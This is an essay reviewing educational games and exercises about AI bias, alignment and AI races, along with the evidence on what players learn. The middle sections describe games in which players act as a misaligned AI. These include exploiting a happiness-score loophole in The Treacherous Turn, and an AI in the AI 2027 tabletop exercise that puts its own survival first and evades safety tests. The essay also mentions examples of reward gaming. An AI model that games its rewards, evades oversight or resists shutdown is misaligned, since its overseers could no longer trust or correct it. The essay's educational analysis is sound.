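The article then compares two sets of labels for a photograph of Seattle. One uses ordinary words such as "building" and "tree", while the other labels the same regions "structure, nonreligious" and "plant, non medicinal". Baker argues that collecting more data doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose what to record.

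In the example above, the classifier performs worst on the lumpy shapes whatever anyone calls them, and two of the three instructions hide this. Readers could overextend the lesson about labels and conclude that bias is only a matter of labelling. The explorable also doesn't change the classifier, so readers learn how to look for unequal errors but not how to reduce them. A game could teach both by letting players add training examples after they find the group with the worst results.

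### AI for Oceans and AI Quests

In Code.org's AI for Oceans, children first train a program to clear rubbish from the sea by labelling pictures as fish or not fish. The game then adds other sea creatures, which the program may classify as rubbish because its training examples didn't include any. Later, players choose a word such as "angry" or "fun" and label fish by whether the word fits, so the model learns one child's opinion. Two children who choose the same word can compare their models and see the disagreement. In Survival of the Best Fit, the player's labels don't affect the model in this way.

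AI Quests is a free game for students aged 11 to 14 from Google Research and the Stanford Accelerator for Learning. *Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (Lee, Madaio and colleagues, 2026) describes the first quest, which is about predicting floods. Students collect data such as rainfall and river flow, judge its quality, then train and test a model. If they choose poor data, the model makes poor predictions.

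The second quest, about an eye disease that can cause blindness, deals with bias more directly. Students first remove patients' names and personal details from the data. They then build a model that works perfectly for one group of patients and badly for another, and must find out why and fix it. In *Morad (Google Research): with AI Quests students learn how artificial intelligence works*, an interview with Tremolada, Ronit Levavi Morad of Google Research describes this as deliberate friction. She also says that "data" meant little to children in the abstract, so the game represents it as collectible memory cards.

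A third quest, Polar Peaks, came out in October 2026. Students clean data and test models as they map neurons to investigate a character's memory loss, as Newsroom America's *Google and Stanford Launch "Polar Peaks" Game to Teach Kids* (2026) reports. By then, players had completed over 400,000 quests, and the game was available in 10 languages.

That is far more use than most games in this field get, but a count of completed quests doesn't measure learning. A student who finishes all three quests may also be counted three times. Google Research's *FAQ* mentions anonymous data on play, including how long each quest takes. Such data can show where students get stuck. To find out whether students learned anything about unfair models, the makers would have to ask them about a model that isn't in the game.

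European universities and companies have developed an escape room about algorithmic bias for ages 12 to 18 and a roulette quiz for university students. Nidhi, Arenas and colleagues described both games in *Game-Based Learning as a Tool for Teaching Ethical AI to Youth* before the pilot tests, so the benefits they list are expectations.

### The experiment with 605 adults

In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), Zhao, Michal and colleagues ran a much stronger test using four of Google's explorables. One was *Datasets Have Worldviews*, and the others covered diversity, fairness and large language models. Nithum Thain of Google Research, a member of the study team, had also helped with *Datasets Have Worldviews*.

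The researchers recruited US adults online, and 605 provided usable data. They randomly assigned each person to one topic and one of three conditions. About 200 people used an interactive article, about 200 read a static PDF with the same explanations, and 204 had no lesson. Each combination of topic and condition had about 50 people.

Before the lesson, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about a case based on a real incident, one on what was wrong and one on how to improve matters. Afterwards they answered questions about a new case on their own topic and three cases on the other topics. They also rated their own AI literacy before and after the lesson.

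The table gives some of the changes within groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

| Topic and question | Lesson | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldviews, overall | Interactive | 0.53 | 0.67 | < .001 |
| Worldviews, overall | None | 0.46 | 0.58 | .047 |
| Worldviews, what is wrong | Interactive | 0.46 | 0.65 | .007 |
| Worldviews, what is wrong | Static | 0.37 | 0.70 | < .001 |
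| Diversity, overall | Interactive | 0.69 | 0.81 | < .001 |
| Diversity, overall | None | 0.63 | 0.71 | .06 |
| Diversity, how to improve | Interactive | 0.65 | 0.86 | < .001 |
| Diversity, how to improve | Static | 0.62 | 0.74 | .05 |
| Diversity, how to improve | None | 0.69 | 0.72 | .65 |
| Fairness, how to improve | Interactive | 0.61 | 0.78 | .01 |
| Fairness, how to improve | Static | 0.61 | 0.65 | .57 |

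The interactive articles did well on solutions for diversity and fairness, but the static text produced the largest gain in the table. Some scores on language models fell in all three conditions.

Zhao and colleagues compared the conditions directly by predicting each person's final score from their first score and the type of lesson. People who read the static text scored 0.01 lower than those who used the interactive version (p = .642), and people who had no lesson scored 0.04 lower (p = .127). Neither difference is significant. The interactive version's advantage over no lesson could be as large as about 0.10, or there could be none.

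People who used the interactive features more didn't reliably learn more either. After controlling for time spent, most correlations between the number of actions and improvement were weak or not significant. One of the few exceptions was on fairness, where people who did more in the parts about identifying problems improved more (r = 0.36), though they may simply have been more interested in the subject.

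### Why the abstract sounds more positive

The abstract's claim that interactive simulations "effectively enhance AI literacy across topics" relies on gains within the interactive group, but people who had no lesson also improved. On worldviews, the interactive group gained 0.14 and the no-lesson group gained 0.12. On diversity, the interactive group's gain of 0.12 was significant and the no-lesson group's gain of 0.08 was not, but that doesn't make the difference between the two gains significant.

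The case questions also changed between the two tests. Before the lesson, for example, people in the interactive diversity group answered questions about a program that screens résumés, and afterwards they answered questions about one that looks for sham marriages. If the second case was easier, scores would rise without any learning, which could explain the improvement among people who had no lesson. A harder second case could explain why scores on language models fell. Comparing conditions is safer than comparing scores between the two tests, because a change in difficulty affects everyone who gets the same questions.

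The abstract's claim about confidence has a similar problem. Self-rated literacy rose significantly on all four topics in the interactive group and on three in the static group. Compared directly, the two groups were practically identical (p = .978), and the difference from no lesson was again not significant. Zhao and colleagues do acknowledge in their discussion that they found no significant differences in learning between conditions.

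### Did the lessons help with other topics?

According to the abstract, the interactive articles also led to greater transfer. Zhao and colleagues compared each group's final score on its own topic with its score on the other topics, and treated the lack of a significant gap as a sign of transfer. The table shows the sum of the gaps for the two kinds of question. An asterisk marks a significant gap.

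| Topic of lesson or test | Interactive | Static | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldviews | −0.01 | 0.22* | 0.02 |
| Diversity | 0.40* | 0.31* | 0.38* |
| Fairness | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.23* |
| Language models | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18* |

By this standard, the interactive articles succeeded on three topics and the static text on two. But the standard is poor, because a person who learned nothing could do equally badly on every topic and count as showing transfer, while people who learned a lot about their own topic would count as evidence against transfer. On diversity, people with no lesson had almost the same gap as those who used the explorable, so most of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of the questions.

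A comparison of people with equal scores on their own topic gives better evidence. Those who had no lesson scored 0.14 lower on the other topics than the interactive group (p = .001). The static group scored 0.06 lower than the interactive group, which is not a significant difference (p = .19). This suggests that using an explorable helps with other topics compared with having no lesson, but it doesn't show that the interactive parts are responsible.

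It is also unclear what people learned that they could use on other topics. Several of the cases offer human review as a possible remedy, so someone who learned to tick that option could do well across topics without understanding any of the models. The final questions also came straight after the lesson, so the study can't show whether people remembered anything later.

The experiment gives designers a reason to write the explanation first and test it as plain text. An interactive version takes more work to make, and the four tested didn't clearly teach more than the static versions.

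### A party game about image generators

Generative models also have biases, which show up when a user leaves details out of a prompt. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy through Reflections on Prompts* (Ma, Chai and colleagues, 2025) presents ImaginAItion, a game in which players compete to expose what an image generator fills in by default. Three players see a picture and have 70 seconds to write the shortest prompt that would recreate it. They then vote for the closest copy. Each vote earns a point, and the player with the longest prompt loses one.

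A player has to guess which details the generator will add that the prompt doesn't mention. The prompt "CEO" tends to produce a middle-aged white man. One player typed only "mother" and got a woman with a baby, which led another to wonder whether "father" would also produce a baby. After each round, the players see the original prompt and can try others. Some errors persist even when the prompt is clear. For example, a request for a horse riding an astronaut still produced an astronaut riding a horse.

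The designers reached these rules through more than ten rounds of prototypes. Players didn't know where to start when they could write any prompt, and filling in blanks made the task too easy for a modern generator. Asking for a short prompt solved both problems. It also makes the game less likely to go out of date, because any generator has to fill in what the user omits.

Ten groups of three adults played six rounds in hour-long online sessions. Before and after playing, they answered seven open-ended questions about how image generators behave, and the researchers graded each answer as accurate, flawed or showing no clear understanding. The share of accurate answers rose from 38.4% to 73.0%. Among self-described novices, it rose from 27.8% to 69.6%, and among more experienced players it rose by 29.2 percentage points.

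This is a large improvement, and written answers are harder to guess than multiple-choice ones. But there was no control group. The questions matched the kinds of prompt in the game, and answering them beforehand may have shown players what to look for. In the explorables experiment, people improved on one topic by 0.12 with no lesson. Two researchers graded a sample of the answers and agreed fairly well, but one of them graded the rest alone. Ma and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of playing from the effect of seeing the examples. Adding a group that looked at the same pictures and prompts without competing would help separate the two.

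In a master's thesis at Leiden University, Li used the same kind of test for *Echoes of Algorithm*, a game in which the player is a journalist who investigates discrimination in hiring. The test involved 42 students and had no comparison group.

Players of ImaginAItion also noticed different things depending on who was in their group. When the game revealed that the prompt for one picture was just "A man", women in mixed groups tried "a woman" to see what would change. In a group of three South Asian men, nobody remarked that the man in the picture was white. To help every group notice such bias, a designer can add a question to the reveal, such as who is missing from the pictures.

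## Games about running an AI laboratory or being a misaligned AI

Many games about the dangers of AI contain no learning algorithm. Instead, the designer writes rules that reward some choices more than others, and players who want to do well end up neglecting safety or turning the planet into paperclips.

The game researcher Ian Bogost coined the term procedural rhetoric for persuasion through a game's rules instead of through words or pictures. In his Cow Clicker (2010), a satire of social games, players could click on a picture of a cow once every six hours or pay to skip the wait. Players could get the point from a week of play without reading any criticism of such games. The drawback of procedural rhetoric is that players act on the designer's premises without seeing anyone defend them.

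### Universal Paperclips

Frank Lantz of New York University released the browser game Universal Paperclips in 2017. It is an incremental game, in which the player raises a number and spends the proceeds on raising it faster. The player is an AI that makes paperclips. At first, each click makes one clip, and the player sells clips to buy machines that make them automatically. Production grows rapidly, then levels off until the player puts money, raw materials or computing time into another breakthrough.

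The lesson depends on the rule that only paperclips count, so everything else the player acquires is useful only for making more of them. The reviewer in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI* has driven public demand for paperclips to 886% and can only guess what this is doing to society. Lantz told GamesBeat, in *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, that once the overall arc was settled, the work was to make each step entertaining in itself. A player therefore gets from a small business to the end of the universe through a series of upgrades that each seemed worth having.

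Schmalzer (2019) argues in *The Ontology of Incremental Games* that the genre makes players think like a machine because the game's system and its outward appearance are the same. In Universal Paperclips, the player sees and acts on the numbers themselves, whereas a racing game hides its calculations behind pictures of cars.

The game is a good introduction to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an AI can be highly intelligent and still have any goal at all. It also shows why an AI with a harmless-sounding goal might seek money, materials and computing power. But it doesn't show how an AI comes to have a goal. The paperclip AI has its goal from the start, and players improve it by buying upgrades rather than training it, so they can't tell whether its makers wrote a bad reward function or it learned the wrong goal from a good reward function.

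It is also unclear how much players learn from their own behaviour. Two million people had played the game by the time of an interview with Lantz described in *2017*, a history of the game, and many had found it hard to stop. This is weak evidence about single-minded AI, because people also find it hard to stop playing Cookie Clicker. Universal Paperclips also offers nothing to do except make paperclips, so its players haven't really chosen paperclips over the world.

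### Two games about running a laboratory

The Choice Before Us and AI Lab are also incremental games, but in both the player has to balance speed against safety. In both games, "alignment" means making an AI's goals match what people want, and a misaligned AI is one whose goals don't match.

In The Choice Before Us, the player runs a small AI laboratory and soon has a rival. The game teaches its lesson through the rule that a player who builds too slowly loses resources to the rival, while one who builds too fast without alignment makes everyone lose. Late in the game, the player can support or oppose a safety framework. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and get shut down. Even then, the pressure continues because the world has come to depend on the laboratory's medicines and materials.

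As the AI grows more powerful, the game's interface may start to misbehave. The maker, Nick, wanted misaligned AI to feel real and a little unsettling, and losing control of the buttons probably conveys that better than a paragraph of text would. But the misbehaviour is scripted, so players can't trace it to anything the AI has learned, and some will think it is a bug. The game should explain it at some point.

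mmilovanovic87, in *AI Lab*, states a similar rule: building too fast without alignment makes revenue collapse, and building too slowly lets rivals overtake the player. The maker is a professor of machine learning, and the game contains more of the subject than the other two. Players manage computing power and the quality of their training data, and have to avoid both overfitting and its opposite, underfitting, in which a model fails to capture even the patterns in its training examples.

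So far, AI Lab is a demo of the first of five planned phases. Rivals arrive in the second, so the demo doesn't include a race. Players instead have to hurry to deploy something useful before the money runs out, which is a reasonable lesson in itself. They also have to deal with "alignment decay", a term that could mislead them because a trained model doesn't change until someone trains it further. The game should make clear what causes the decay.

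### The Treacherous Turn

In The Treacherous Turn, a tabletop role-playing game, the players together control a misaligned AI in the modern world. A game master plays the humans who oppose it. The name refers to the moment when an AI that behaved well while it was weak stops behaving well.

*The Treacherous Turn is finished*, the announcement of the game, describes a starter scenario in which the players together act as a game-playing AI whose unfamiliar new game is the real world. Its score is the number of expressions of human happiness. The lesson comes from this scoring rule, because players can look for ways to increase expressions of happiness without increasing happiness itself. The cleaning robot that hid dirt from its sensor exploited a similar gap, but here people find the loophole by discussing it, so everyone at the table hears the reasoning.

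The announcement recommends the game as a way to "red team" AI safety, meaning to look for weaknesses by thinking like an opponent. Players do have to consider what the humans know and how they might respond. But players also draw on human motives and film plots, and the game master decides whether a scheme succeeds, so a plan that works in the game may be poor evidence of what a real AI could do.

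The makers designed the game almost entirely to be fun because they thought it would be useless otherwise. But the announcement put off at least one reader because it began with the game's value for safety research.

### Intelligence Rising

Computer games apply the same rules to everyone, whereas in a facilitated exercise players can propose almost anything and a person decides what happens. Intelligence Rising, the best documented of these exercises about AI, grew out of a three-person role-play at Oxford in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) presented an early version.

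Players form at least four teams, which represent governments and technology companies. In each round, every team chooses up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among possible technologies. No team knows what the others have chosen until the facilitator resolves all the moves together, and some moves stay secret even then. The two-action limit forces teams to prioritize, so a government that uses both actions on a trade dispute has none left for AI that round.

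Research moves the teams up a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which. The top of the tree is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the industrial revolution did. New products create harms, called "concerns", that players can try to reduce. Each team has its own victory conditions, but all the teams can lose together.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually developed AI faster than governments could respond. Theft of AI models or secret methods was among the most common events, and teams that had neglected security often found out only near the end. In almost every game, at least one team championed safety, but this didn't guarantee a good result. Games went better when states cooperated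 or when the players paused before building the most advanced AI.

Gruetzemacher told Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), that a shortened version of the game takes about three hours and that attempts to make it any shorter don't work. That length is a serious limitation for a school or a short workshop. Players are also more engaged in person, since people online tend to start checking their email.

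### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI research by AI systems leads very quickly to superhuman AI. The project's tabletop exercise lets people play out what might happen instead. It covers much less time than Intelligence Rising and, unlike that game, gives the AI its own player.

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project exercise |
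|---|---|---|
| Usual number of players | 4 to 12 | About a dozen in one session |
| Length | About 4 hours | 3 to 4 hours in one version |
| Time covered by a round | 2 years | 1 to 3 months |
| Starting point | Before the most advanced AI | AI already matches or exceeds expert programmers |
| Who decides how safe the AI is | Mainly the facilitator | Dice set its goals, and a player acts on them |

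Local groups vary the format. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a version whose roles include the US government, China, the press and public, and a leading company's management and safety team. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Parzival's *ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise* announces a Munich session with planned turns of ten minutes instead of thirty. *AGI Animals wargame* describes a version for leaders of the animal movement. Its organisers first ran the original unchanged to learn how it worked.

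In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI. Dice rolls determined the AI's values, which weren't evil but put its own survival above the good of humanity. One problem with the role, Adler notes, is that no human player can plan as well as a superhuman AI.

The dice improve on the safety rules in the laboratory games because the human players can't simply pay to raise an alignment score. They have to decide how far to trust an AI whose goals they don't know, and it may turn out to be trustworthy. One participant described a session in which the AI wanted power but accepted some ethical limits. The companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for blatant misconduct, which the AI avoided.

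The same participant had played two versions of the scenario. When a cautious and competent US government led an international pause, the humans won easily. When China was the cautious power instead, the AIs won easily, because China had less computing power and influence to get others to agree. Comparing the two sessions teaches more than either one alone because it draws attention to a condition that changed the result. But the human decisions and dice rolls also differed, so one game of each version can't settle a question about foreign policy.

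### What players believe they learned

The published evidence that these exercises change beliefs consists mostly of impressions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw that players' beliefs could change greatly. Players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms early in a game, and more about catastrophe later. The facilitators also thought players became humbler about their plans and more aware of cybersecurity. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that these are impressions from talking with players during and just after games.

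There are good reasons for this warning. The three facilitators whose memories supplied the findings had also designed the game and written the paper, along with a fourth author who led the discussion. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The players weren't typical either, since at least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Organisers survey players before and after the game, according to *Intelligence Rising* from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where much of the work took place, but in 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the survey and interview results to a later publication.

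*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* reports that the AI Futures exercise received positive reviews and that people found it useful for thinking about how AI will develop. This shows that people liked the exercise, but not that they learned from it. Adler reports a change of mind, but already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. A new way of thinking about a familiar danger is worth having, but it is little evidence of how the exercise would affect a sceptic or a beginner.

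A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* had played the AI Futures exercise for more than six hours and The Endgame, a similar exercise for about 40 people, for an hour and a half. They thought they had "maybe" learned about as much from each. This is only one person's estimate, but it gives designers a reason to check whether the extra hours add anything.

Some exercises are run to study the players' decisions rather than to teach the players, so they need a different standard. RAND, a US research organisation, runs exercises in which the players advise a government during an AI crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) drew policy lessons from such games, including that governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. These lessons don't show whether the players themselves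 learned anything.

*The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games* (2026) describes a study in which players of a misinformation game felt they had learned more than people who read an informational text, although their gain in knowledge wasn't significantly different. A study with 196 people had more encouraging results for Bad News, a game in which the player spreads misinformation. Its players improved more at spotting manipulative techniques than people who played Tetris. Playing the villain can therefore teach something, although it is easier to teach more than Tetris does than to teach more than a good article.

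### Does the designer assume the conclusion?

Nick's case for The Choice Before Us is that "sometimes a game gets through where an essay wouldn't." The maker of AI Lab similarly wants players to feel the incentive to cut corners instead of just reading about it. Someone who reads that competition makes companies careless can agree and still assume they would behave better. They will find that harder to believe after playing a game in which they skipped the safety work because a rival was catching up.

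But the player skipped it because of numbers that the designer chose. The developers of a planned game about ethics and AI alignment met this objection when they asked for advice on an internet forum. A teacher of game theory suggested a small game in which several AI companies each decide how much risk to take of ending the world. Those that take more risk than the others score higher if the world survives. Another commenter objected that a game meant to teach why optimism is dangerous can't just assume that unaligned AI ends the world. The teacher agreed that the game wouldn't show why AI was dangerous, but said it would explain why companies find it hard to coordinate.

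A numerical example supports both of them. Suppose four companies have 100 points each, and all of them lose everything if the world ends. Each reckless company takes 10 points from each careful one and adds five percentage points to the chance that the world ends. The table gives a company's expected score.

| Reckless rivals | Score if careful | Score if reckless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 123.5 |
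| 1 | 85.5 | 108 |
| 2 | 72 | 93.5 |
| 3 | 59.5 | 80 |

Each player can expect a higher score by being reckless, whatever the others do, but when all four are reckless, each can expect only 80 points instead of 100. Players can discover this trap for themselves, and it can arise without anyone being stupid or wicked.

If each reckless company instead adds 25 percentage points to the danger, a company that is reckless alone can expect 130 × 0.75 = 97.5 points, less than the 100 it gets by being careful. Being careful is then the best choice whatever the others do, so there is no race. The game can teach players the consequences of each level of danger, but not what the real level is.

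The same problem affects the larger exercises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues made AI progress in Intelligence Rising faster than their own median estimates, so that players would conclude real progress might be faster than expected. They also designed it so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. Their finding that governments struggled to keep up therefore comes partly from the rules. They disclose both choices, and they say that real progress turned out closer to the game's pace than they had expected.

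Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues drew on tabletop exercises when they wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures exercise now takes its starting point and pace from that forecast. If events in the exercise resemble the forecast, the resemblance is therefore not independent support for it.

Designers can also assume that the problem is easier than it is. In The Choice Before Us, players win by building "Tool AI" with a limited scope, in keeping with the essay that inspired the contest the game was made for. The game's safety framework also usually detects cheating by the rival. A player might reasonably doubt both that limited AI would be enough and that anyone could enforce such a framework. Even a simple alignment score implies that someone can measure alignment and knows what improving it would take.

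The choice of roles can build assumptions into a game. The notes on megagame design point out that including only the US and China as states perhaps presupposes conflict between them. But an accurate set of roles isn't always enjoyable to play. In The Endgame, the European Union role was dropped because it had so little to do.

Such games can still be useful. A reader who doubts a premise in an essay can stop and look for the evidence, and a designer can give players a similar chance to question a game by listing its main assumptions and letting them change one. In the four-company game, a slider could set how much danger each reckless company adds. Players could then look for the point where racing is no longer worthwhile and debate whether the real danger is above or below it.

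### Getting the idea into the rules

The developers of the planned ethics game asked which concepts it had to include. Their draft began with the two ways of giving an AI values. If people program the values in, they have to agree on them and express them in code, and may fall back on a proxy such as the number of links that users click. If the AI learns its values, people have to choose the data, and the AI may still generalise badly or find exploits. The draft also included the orthogonality thesis and the tendency of many different goals to make an AI gather resources and resist being shut down. That tendency makes it risky to run a system, see what goes wrong and fix it afterwards.

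This list would suit an essay, but the developers planned to convey it through short dialogues and small games. One commenter advised them to "show, don't tell", since a game is only about the concepts that players meet while playing. Another recalled a browser game meant to teach why catch shares, which divide the permitted catch among fishers, help keep fishing sustainable. The idea appeared only at the end, and the commenter was bored after half an hour and still hadn't reached it. Similarly, players who stop The Choice Before Us early will never see its safety framework.

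A game built around the right ideas can also fail to change players' minds. One developer spent a year making a video game meant to lead players naturally to the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Reviews were positive, but only around a thousand people played the main part. The developer interviewed ten of the reviewers, and none reported any change in behaviour or thinking. The developer concluded that a piece of writing would have delivered the message more efficiently.

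Ten interviews are too few to establish that games never persuade people, and the game in question wasn't about AI. Its developer thought that games could shift people's values, and recalled several commercial games that had increased their own concern for animals and for people elsewhere in the world. Much of that interest stayed vague until the developer came across effective altruism. A game meant to replace an essay about AI may similarly make someone curious enough to read the essay.

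## Keeping players engaged without removing the difficulty

Some difficulty is worth keeping in a game, even though designers are tempted to remove it because a player who gives up early learns nothing from the rest. If a player expects a boat to finish the race and it circles for points instead, the player learns about rewards by working out why the prediction was wrong. A player who can't find the button that starts training, or who loses because of an unlucky run, also has to make an effort but learns nothing about rewards.

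Reinforcement learning produces a lot of this wasted effort. In a game about training an agent, the player chooses the settings and sees the result only after the agent has made thousands of moves, while in most puzzle games players soon see whether a move helped. As in ArtBot, players who see only the final result can't tell whether a failure comes from bad rewards, too little training or unlucky exploration.

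### Bad settings or bad luck

Suppose good settings produce a successful agent in 80% of training runs and poor settings in 40%. Of 200 players who each train one agent, half have chosen good settings and half poor ones. The agent fails for 20 of the players with good settings and 60 of those with poor settings. So a player whose agent fails still has a 20 in 80, or 25%, chance of having chosen good settings. A success is no more conclusive, since a third of the successful agents come from poor settings.

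A repair is even harder to judge. Suppose a player correctly replaces poor settings with good ones and trains one agent with each. The chance that the first agent fails and the second succeeds is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. In another 44% of cases both agents get the same result, and in the remaining 8% the repair seems to have made things worse. More than half of the players who find the right repair therefore see no improvement.

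If the game trains ten agents with the same settings and shows the results together, the player can expect about eight successes from good settings and four from poor ones.

| Successes in ten runs | Chance that the settings are good |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 6 | 44% |
| 7 | 83% |
| 8 | 97% |

A player who accepts settings only if at least seven agents succeed will be wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 30% when judging by one run. With ten runs before and after a correct repair, the number of successes goes up in about 96% of cases.

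### Four remedies compared

Running several agents at once is the most direct way to deal with luck. It takes more computing time, since ten of ArtBot's training sessions would take between 5 and 30 minutes if run one after another. Ten agents are also harder to follow than one, so a game could show one maze at full size and the other nine as small pictures with a count of successes.

Fixing the random seed is an easy way to make a run repeatable. The seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, so the same seed and settings always produce the same run. A teacher can use this to show a class a particular failure. But if poor settings happen to succeed with that seed, they will succeed every time the player checks. Using the same ten seeds before and after each change is better, because the results are still repeatable but don't depend on a single lucky run.

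Faster training shortens the wait and makes it feasible to give each agent more practice, which prevents failures caused by too little practice. It reduces the effect of luck only if the game uses the time saved for more training runs.

Replaying the decisive moment helps players connect a result with a choice they made minutes earlier. In the level with a loop and an exit, the game could replay the visit when the agent's estimate for looping first exceeded its estimate for leaving. The designer has to define this moment precisely enough for the program to find it. A replay can also mislead, because players may mistake a vivid accident in one run for an explanation of the result. Replaying a typical run among the ten is safer.

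Multiple runs and a replay are probably the best combination for a game about reward functions. Players can use the runs to see whether a change made a difference, and the replay to see how it did.

### What happened to Project Basilisk

In the browser game *Project Basilisk* (motion-cactus, 2026), the player runs an AI laboratory racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Only the first laboratory to succeed wins, and being careful takes time. The maker originally thought of the game as a sermon about this pressure.

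The maker began with twelve core values for the design and cut them to one: players should discover the game's moral through their own actions. Where this wasn't possible in the simulation, the maker prioritized meaning, then education, balance and fun, in that order.

The game's maker reported that the launch went badly. Nearly two-thirds of players left within five minutes, and many gave the game one star. It was meant to last about 80 minutes, but fewer than 1% of players finished it in the first 24 hours. The completion rate rose over the next few days as people came back. High ratings also began to appear, so players seemed either to love the game or to hate it.

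The maker then looked at where players had stopped. Nearly half of those who quit had first clicked around the screen for a while, apparently unsure what to do. Because these players had shown some interest, the maker made a proper tutorial the first priority. Most players went through it, and they finished the game at four times the rate of players who didn't.

This doesn't prove that the tutorial helped. Many people left before reading its first message, so they could neither take the tutorial nor finish the game. Suppose that of 1,000 players, 300 leave this way, 100 stay but skip the tutorial, and 600 take it. If the tutorial is useless and 4% of everyone who stays finishes the game, there would still be the same fourfold difference, because 24 of the 600 who took the tutorial would finish (4%), compared with 4 of the 400 who didn't (1%).

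Comparing players before and after Project Basilisk's March 2 update wouldn't isolate the tutorial's effect. galaxy.click's *all updates for Project Basilisk* (2026) shows that the update both expanded the tutorial and made early research easier to unlock. To measure the tutorial's effect, the maker could show it to a random half of new players and compare all players in the two halves, including those who quit right away.

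### The changes that the maker refused

After looking at the statistics, the maker considered four other ways to keep people playing: simplifying the rules so that players could get by without understanding them, easing the conflict between speed and safety so that nobody could lose, removing the downsides of the hard choices, and smoothing over the confusing parts of the concepts. The maker rejected all four because they would have removed what the game was about. Later updates added speed controls and slowed the rivals down early in the game, which made the game less tedious and less punishing at the start while keeping the race.

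This was a sensible limit, although nobody measured whether the version the maker protected taught anything. Comments on the game's page offer mixed evidence. One player began to look into the current state of AI because of the game, while another praised it for showing how a company works, which is not what it was meant to teach.

The comments also suggest that some unhelpful difficulty remained. One player who finished the game complained that "you just feel like you randomly lost", because the screen didn't show how far ahead the rival was. The same player had never won by waiting instead of deploying early. The maker wanted players to feel pressure to deploy early, but a player who can't see why waiting failed may blame chance or poor balancing. Another player gave up after four runs because they didn't want to play through half a dozen 40-minute attempts to find the right strategy.

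Other players liked the game because they could lose. One wrote a long strategy guide and praised the game's risk and challenge. The site recorded 1,901 plays and 1,658 hours, an average of 52 minutes per play. If most people left within minutes, a minority must have played for hours. The game's average rating there was 3.3 stars from 70 ratings. Its page on another site, monocular's *Project Basilisk*, showed an average of 4.4 stars from only ten ratings.

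### Boredom does more harm than frustration

Research on learners' emotions gives some support to designers who would rather frustrate players than bore them. Baker, D'Mello and colleagues studied about 200 students who used a conversational tutor, a mathematics tutor or a puzzle game called The Incredible Machine (*Better to Be Frustrated than Bored*, 2011). On average, the students spent 60% of the time concentrating, 13% confused, about 5% bored and about 5% frustrated.

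Baker and colleagues measured how likely each state was to continue from one observation to the next. On their scale, 0 means the state was no more likely to continue than its overall frequency would suggest, and 1 means it was certain to continue.

| Learning environment | Boredom | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational tutor | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Puzzle game | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Mathematics tutor | 0.21 | 0.07 |

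Boredom was the more persistent state in all three. Bored students using the mathematics tutor were also more likely to start "gaming the system", which means guessing systematically or abusing the hints to get correct answers without learning. None of the 39 students who became frustrated while using the tutor were gaming the system at the next observation.

The evidence from the puzzle game is weaker, because only eight of its players were ever bored. An earlier study that Baker and colleagues cite also found that students who reported frustration in a questionnaire gamed the system more. But *Comparing the Incidence and Persistence of Learners' Affect During Interactions* (Rodrigo and Baker, 2011) found persistent boredom in all seven environments it compared. Frustration was less persistent, and educational games seemed to interrupt it more than tutoring programs did.

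Keeping the game difficult does not justify frustrating players with unlucky training runs. Baker and colleagues cite Mentis's argument that frustration matters when its cause is outside the user's control, such as a program bug. A player whose good settings fail by chance is in much the same position.

### When confusion helps

*Confusion* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014) describes experiments closer to the situation of a player whose prediction has failed. Learners discussed flawed research studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. In some discussions, the characters contradicted each other and the learner had to decide who was right. The program corrected every false statement before the end.

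Learners who were confused by the contradictions learned substantially more from discussions that contained one than from discussions that didn't. They also did better on some new case studies that were very different from those they had discussed. Learners who weren't confused gained nothing extra. The experimenters controlled who heard a contradiction but not who became confused by it, so part of the difference may be that attentive learners were more likely to notice the contradiction.

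Confusion also has to end. D'Mello and Graesser propose that a learner who stays confused for too long becomes frustrated, then bored. In another of their experiments, people tried to diagnose faults in devices such as doorbells. Those who partly resolved their confusion did better on a later test than those who stayed confused. The summary of *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014) likewise includes the condition that confusion be appropriately induced, regulated and resolved.

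Designers can't count on players to say when they are confused. In 28 tutoring sessions, D'Mello and Graesser found only one explicit statement of confusion among 1,167 responses. In the experiments with contradictions, learners were reluctant to admit confusion, but it showed in their answers to questions asked immediately afterwards. A game can similarly ask players to predict what the agent will do next, and their answers will reveal more than an "I'm confused" button would.

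Several studies have tried to determine how much confusion or frustration is too much. *Sequences of Frustration and Confusion, and Learning* (Liu and Pataranutaporn, 2013) analysed 85 students who used an algebra tutor, with software estimating each student's state every 20 seconds. Short spells of frustration were correlated with larger learning gains (about 0.2 to 0.27), but longer spells were not. These results were only marginally significant, and none of the results for confusion alone remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The software was also only moderately accurate at recognising either state.

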